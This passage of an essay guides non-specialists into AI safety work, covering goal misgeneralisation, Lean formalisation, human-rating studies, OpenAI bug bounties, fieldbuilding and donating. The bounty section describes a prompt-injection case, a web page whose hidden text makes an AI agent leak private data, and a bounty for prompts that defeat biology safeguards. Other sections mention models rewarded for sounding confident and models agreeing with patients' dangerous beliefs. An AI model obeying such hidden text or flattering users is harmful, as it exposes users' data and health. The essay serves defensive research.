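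Levine reduces the game to one dimension. The agent moves along a corridor of five numbered squares, with the coin on square 5 and the agent starting on any of the others. "Move right" and "go to the coin" always give the same move, so the training data fits both rules equally well. To find out which one a network has learned, a researcher could put the agent on square 3 and the coin on square 1. Levine asks how likely the network is to move right in such a test, given its random initial values. The answer may depend on the network's size, how it receives the positions, and the fraction of training episodes with the coin in a random place.

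Mathematicians know the answer for the simplest policies, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. It depends on how the network receives the positions, and the starting values don't matter. Two invented encodings show why, if a positive total means "right" and a negative one means "left":

- The network receives one number, the coin's position minus the agent's. In training this number is always positive and the correct move is always right, so the weight becomes positive. In the test the number is 1 − 3 = −2, the total is negative, and the agent goes left to the coin.
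- The network receives the two positions separately. Both numbers are always positive in training, so both weights eventually become positive. The test positions, 3 and 1, are also positive, so the agent moves right, away from the coin.

The agents learned different goals from identical training episodes. For networks with a finite hidden layer, the problem is open even if the layer has only two units and the coin never moves in training. A student could train a thousand such networks in an afternoon, count how many move right, and look for a formula. Proving the formula might take her months, or she might never manage it.

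She may not need a busy expert to check the proof. Lean, a program known as a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Levine points readers to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of Lean proofs maintained by Mario Brčić, which includes verdicts on solutions submitted to Levine's problems. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so somebody still has to read it. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem that any prime number equal to 4 is odd. Lean accepts it because no prime equals 4, but the theorem reveals nothing about primes.

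Other researchers have already used some of this work. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch while auditing problems for Levine. The proof is about computer programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Critch corrected the theorem, and other researchers have proved a version of it in Lean. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) used Lean to work out what many pairs of such programs would do. It traces the unresolved pairs to a single question about the lengths of proofs. That question is close to another of Levine's eight problems, so progress on that problem could be useful immediately.

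The coin problem is further from practical use, because a theorem about a tiny network in a corridor may not apply to a language model. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, concedes that theoretical AI safety currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. AI models also wrote many of the problems in Levine's repository. One produced about 200 pages in a night and another filtered them. A mathematician who shows that one of these problems is trivial or badly posed would save others time, and Levine asks for such corrections.

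Outsiders also face strong competition from AI in proving theorems that somebody has already stated. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) answers a question from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy about two ways of compressing a sequence. Kosoy had shown that one description is longer than the other by a factor of at most about *n*^(1/3) for a sequence of length *n*, and the paper lowers the exponent to 1/4, the best possible. AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. Mayer chose the question, selected the results, and checked the main definitions and statements.

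*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which only 103 were still open and 93 partly solved. That makes AI look more successful than it is, since people mostly write papers about attempts that worked. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) is a fairer test because its problems were chosen beforehand. GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem and produced no solution that passed the checks. OpenAI's internal systems then proposed solutions to 21 problems, and the researchers judged ten of those solutions genuine. A mathematics student should probably use these systems as Mayer did, and spend her own time choosing questions and checking what the statements mean.

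### Social scientists and subject experts

Developers train models on people's judgements, so they need to know when those judgements fail. A psychologist could show 400 people ten chatbot answers each, five of them with a factual error. One group would see the answers in confident language and the other in cautious language. If the first group misses more errors, then training on people's ratings may reward a model for sounding confident.

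The psychologist's ethics board would review the plan, and other researchers would review the results. The study would probably take several months, mostly for design, approval and analysis. Paying each participant $4 for 20 minutes would cost $1,600 in total. Few alignment researchers have run studies like this; Silva found that only about 1% of safety papers include a study of people. This leaves many questions open, but it also means that a psychologist can't assume developers will use the answer. They would be much more likely to use it if the psychologist worked with someone who trains models.

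Experts in other subjects can write test questions. A lawyer might write a question about tenancy law and a marking scheme, then ask a second lawyer to answer it without seeing the scheme. If they disagree, the question is ambiguous or one of them is wrong, and it shouldn't go into the test until they settle the matter. A good question could take several hours.

The demand is clearest for questions that measure what AI can do. Epoch AI says on its *FrontierMath* pages that it is commissioning unsolved problems from mathematicians, and it also appealed for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. Such problems help people follow AI's progress, but writing them is not alignment research. Someone who wants to work on alignment would do better to write questions about how a model behaves, such as whether it admits that it doesn't know the answer.

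### Security testers: bounties and their limits

Companies pay outsiders to report faults through bug bounties, and OpenAI has three relevant ones. In March it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for faults that could cause harm but aren't ordinary security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the top reward as $7,500.

| OpenAI programme | What the tester looks for | Who can take part | Highest reward |
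|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful behaviour by AI agents, leaks of confidential information, ways around account rules | The public | $7,500 |
| Bio Bounty Program | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on dangerous biology | Approved applicants | $50,000 |
| Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | Independent security researchers | $100,000 before bonuses |

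The public programme is narrower than its name suggests. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), it excludes jailbreaks, faults that are easy to find, and ways of getting a chatbot to break content rules without causing harm. A typical valid report would describe a web page with hidden text that makes an AI agent reveal the user's private data. The attack must work at least half the time. Ten attempts aren't enough to establish this, because an attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of them. Its chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100 attempts is only about 3%.

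Biologists and experienced red-teamers can apply to OpenAI's private biology bounty programme. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer five biology questions it should refuse. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for a prompt that could help someone make a weapon, but it stops testers from building a public research record and other researchers from learning from their findings.

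Outsiders can earn the most by reporting security vulnerabilities. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the new maximum of $172,000 is for exceptional findings. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* adds that the figure is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid anyone that amount. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for finding a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

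Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what a newcomer will earn. If she has a 5% chance of finding a $7,500 fault in 100 hours, she can expect $3.75 an hour. Her report may also wait in a queue, because AI makes it easy to produce reports that look plausible. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some written with AI. A short report with steps the company can repeat has a much better chance of being accepted, and OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for a reliable demonstration.

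A tester also needs permission, because getting into a computer system without authorisation can be a crime in the United States, Britain and many other countries, even if the tester means well. A bounty programme authorises testing in advance, but only within its rules. OpenAI, for example, can't give permission on behalf of another company, so if an agent connects to an outside service, the tester has to follow that service's terms as well.

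Someone who tries jailbreaks outside a programme has none of this protection and could lose their account. Before starting, a tester should check whether the programme covers the exact product and method, and whether the company promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

### Organisers and managers

Research managers help researchers plan projects and keep to a schedule, and they notice when researchers are stuck. The field also needs people for operations and fieldbuilding. An organisation's leaders judge all this work, usually by whether projects finish and participants find useful jobs. A volunteer can organise a talk within a few weeks, but employers want years of experience for senior posts.

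Employers report shortages even though many people apply. 80,000 Hours describes an organisation that received thousands of applications for its policy fellowship but found only a few qualified candidates to help run it. It also cites an estimate of about 300 non-research fellows trained in 2026, compared with around 2,000 research fellows. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek reports hearing that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

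Part of the explanation, according to Żurek, is that employers need people who have senior experience and also care about the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced outsiders with no interest in AI safety. The difficulty varies by job, since an accountant or lawyer can often come straight from another industry, but the manager of a research programme usually needs to know the field.

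Employers may also be looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that there is almost no pool of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and the neighbouring effective altruism community. When a reader questioned this, Żurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find. Another reader then objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. The supply does seem large, though a trade union organiser would still have to learn which AI safety projects are worth supporting.

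80,000 Hours argues that this work multiplies a person's effect. Its example is BlueDot, which has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to enter the field, the courses account for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the figure would be about 20.

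The multiplier also depends on what the field lacks. Another course for juniors does little if its graduates end up competing for the same supervisors. A good head of operations, by contrast, could give an organisation the capacity to hire several more researchers. Grantmaking is also short of people. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide allocate hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety.

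80,000 Hours says that fieldbuilders often receive less training than researchers, and that employers outside AI safety may not value the experience. A badly run group can also discourage capable people. Facilitating one course or organising one event lets a newcomer find out whether they are good at this work without a large commitment.

### People without technical training

Laypeople can help in several ways without doing research. For example, they can volunteer to provide data for a psychologist's study of human judgement. Volunteering usually takes an hour or less and requires no knowledge of AI.

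Outsiders can educate people by explaining AI risk to friends or translating a good introduction into another language. A second speaker of that language who understands the subject should check the translation, because a small mistake can make an uncertain forecast sound certain. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* also encourages people to comment on LessWrong. One reader objected that the site doesn't need many comments from new users, and the post's author replied that voting filters out the bad ones. That objection is stronger now that the moderators have so many AI-written submissions to review. A clear talk at a local library would probably do more good than another comment.

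Outsiders can fund other people's research. Żurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which can't support some kinds of project. Small donors can fill some of those gaps. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* suggests Manifund, a site where many projects ask for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Donors there have to judge each project themselves or rely on someone they trust. The post also suggests the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmakers choose projects on donors' behalf.

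Political action, which also isn't research, may matter more than research if MIRI is right that alignment researchers need more time. According to Levine, by September 2026 a bill to ban superintelligence was before the UK House of Commons, and US legislators had announced another. In an hour, a voter can write to a representative about a specific proposal. Protest is another option, and the LessWrong post mentions the million people who demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in 1982. A protest of that size shows that many people care, but showing that it changed policy is much harder.

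### A nurse with five hours a week

A nurse who spends five hours a week on AI safety has about 250 hours a year. That isn't enough to make her a machine-learning researcher soon, but she could write a test of whether models agree with patients' dangerous mistakes.

Each item would have two versions. In one, a person with type 1 diabetes who is vomiting and can't eat asks what to do about insulin. In the other, the same person says that it must be safe to stop taking insulin, which is wrong, and stopping could be fatal. If a model answers 54 of 60 neutral questions correctly but only 42 of the 60 that contain a mistaken belief, those beliefs caused 12 more errors. At two hours a pair, including a check by a colleague, the 60 pairs would take her 24 weeks.

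She could instead work the five hours as extra shifts and donate the money. If she earned $30 an hour after tax, she would have $7,500 after 50 weeks, enough to fund a small project or a good part of one.

The nurse should send three sample pairs to a few researchers who study this fault. If one of them agrees to use the test, writing it is the better choice, because few alignment researchers have her clinical knowledge. If nobody agrees, the money will probably do more good than an unused test. A nurse who is already exhausted should do neither.

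### A software engineer with ten years' experience

For an engineer who has led a team, the main research option is a job building evaluations. If she would do 20% more useful work than the person who would otherwise be hired (an invented figure), she adds a fifth of a researcher's output by taking the job.

She could instead manage five researchers. If the job would otherwise stay empty and she made each of them 15% more productive, she would add 0.75 of a researcher's output. If a runner-up would have made them 10% more productive, she would add only 0.25, which is hardly better than the evaluation job. So her choice depends mostly on whether the employer has another suitable candidate.

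Research managers are reportedly in short supply, which suggests that many employers struggle to fill these posts. An engineer who has led a team also has an advantage over managers from non-technical backgrounds, since some people who hire in this field find it easier to teach an engineer to manage than to teach a manager the technical side. If she enjoyed leading her team, she should apply for management posts first and ask each employer how long the post has been open. If she disliked it, she should build evaluations, because an unhappy manager could make five people less productive.

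### A mathematics student

A mathematics student with a free summer could work on Levine's coin problem. She would spend the first week training small networks and looking for a pattern, then try to prove it for the smallest case. AI systems could help with the proof and the Lean code. Even if she failed, she would have learned how training selects one solution from many.

Her other option is to start an AI safety group at her university. This can lead to something large. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. The organisation Kairos offers training and mentorship to student organisers. But most groups will not grow into a programme like MATS, and many of the students they recruit will compete for the same crowded fellowships.

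The coin problem is the better use of the summer if she likes proofs, because she would not displace anybody and other people could check her answer. Starting the group would be better if she already enjoys organising and her university doesn't have one, especially if she can interest classmates in security or operations as well as research. She could work on the problem for ten weeks, then show what she has to a mathematician who works on learning theory. If the mathematician sees nothing worth pursuing, she can still start the group in the autumn.
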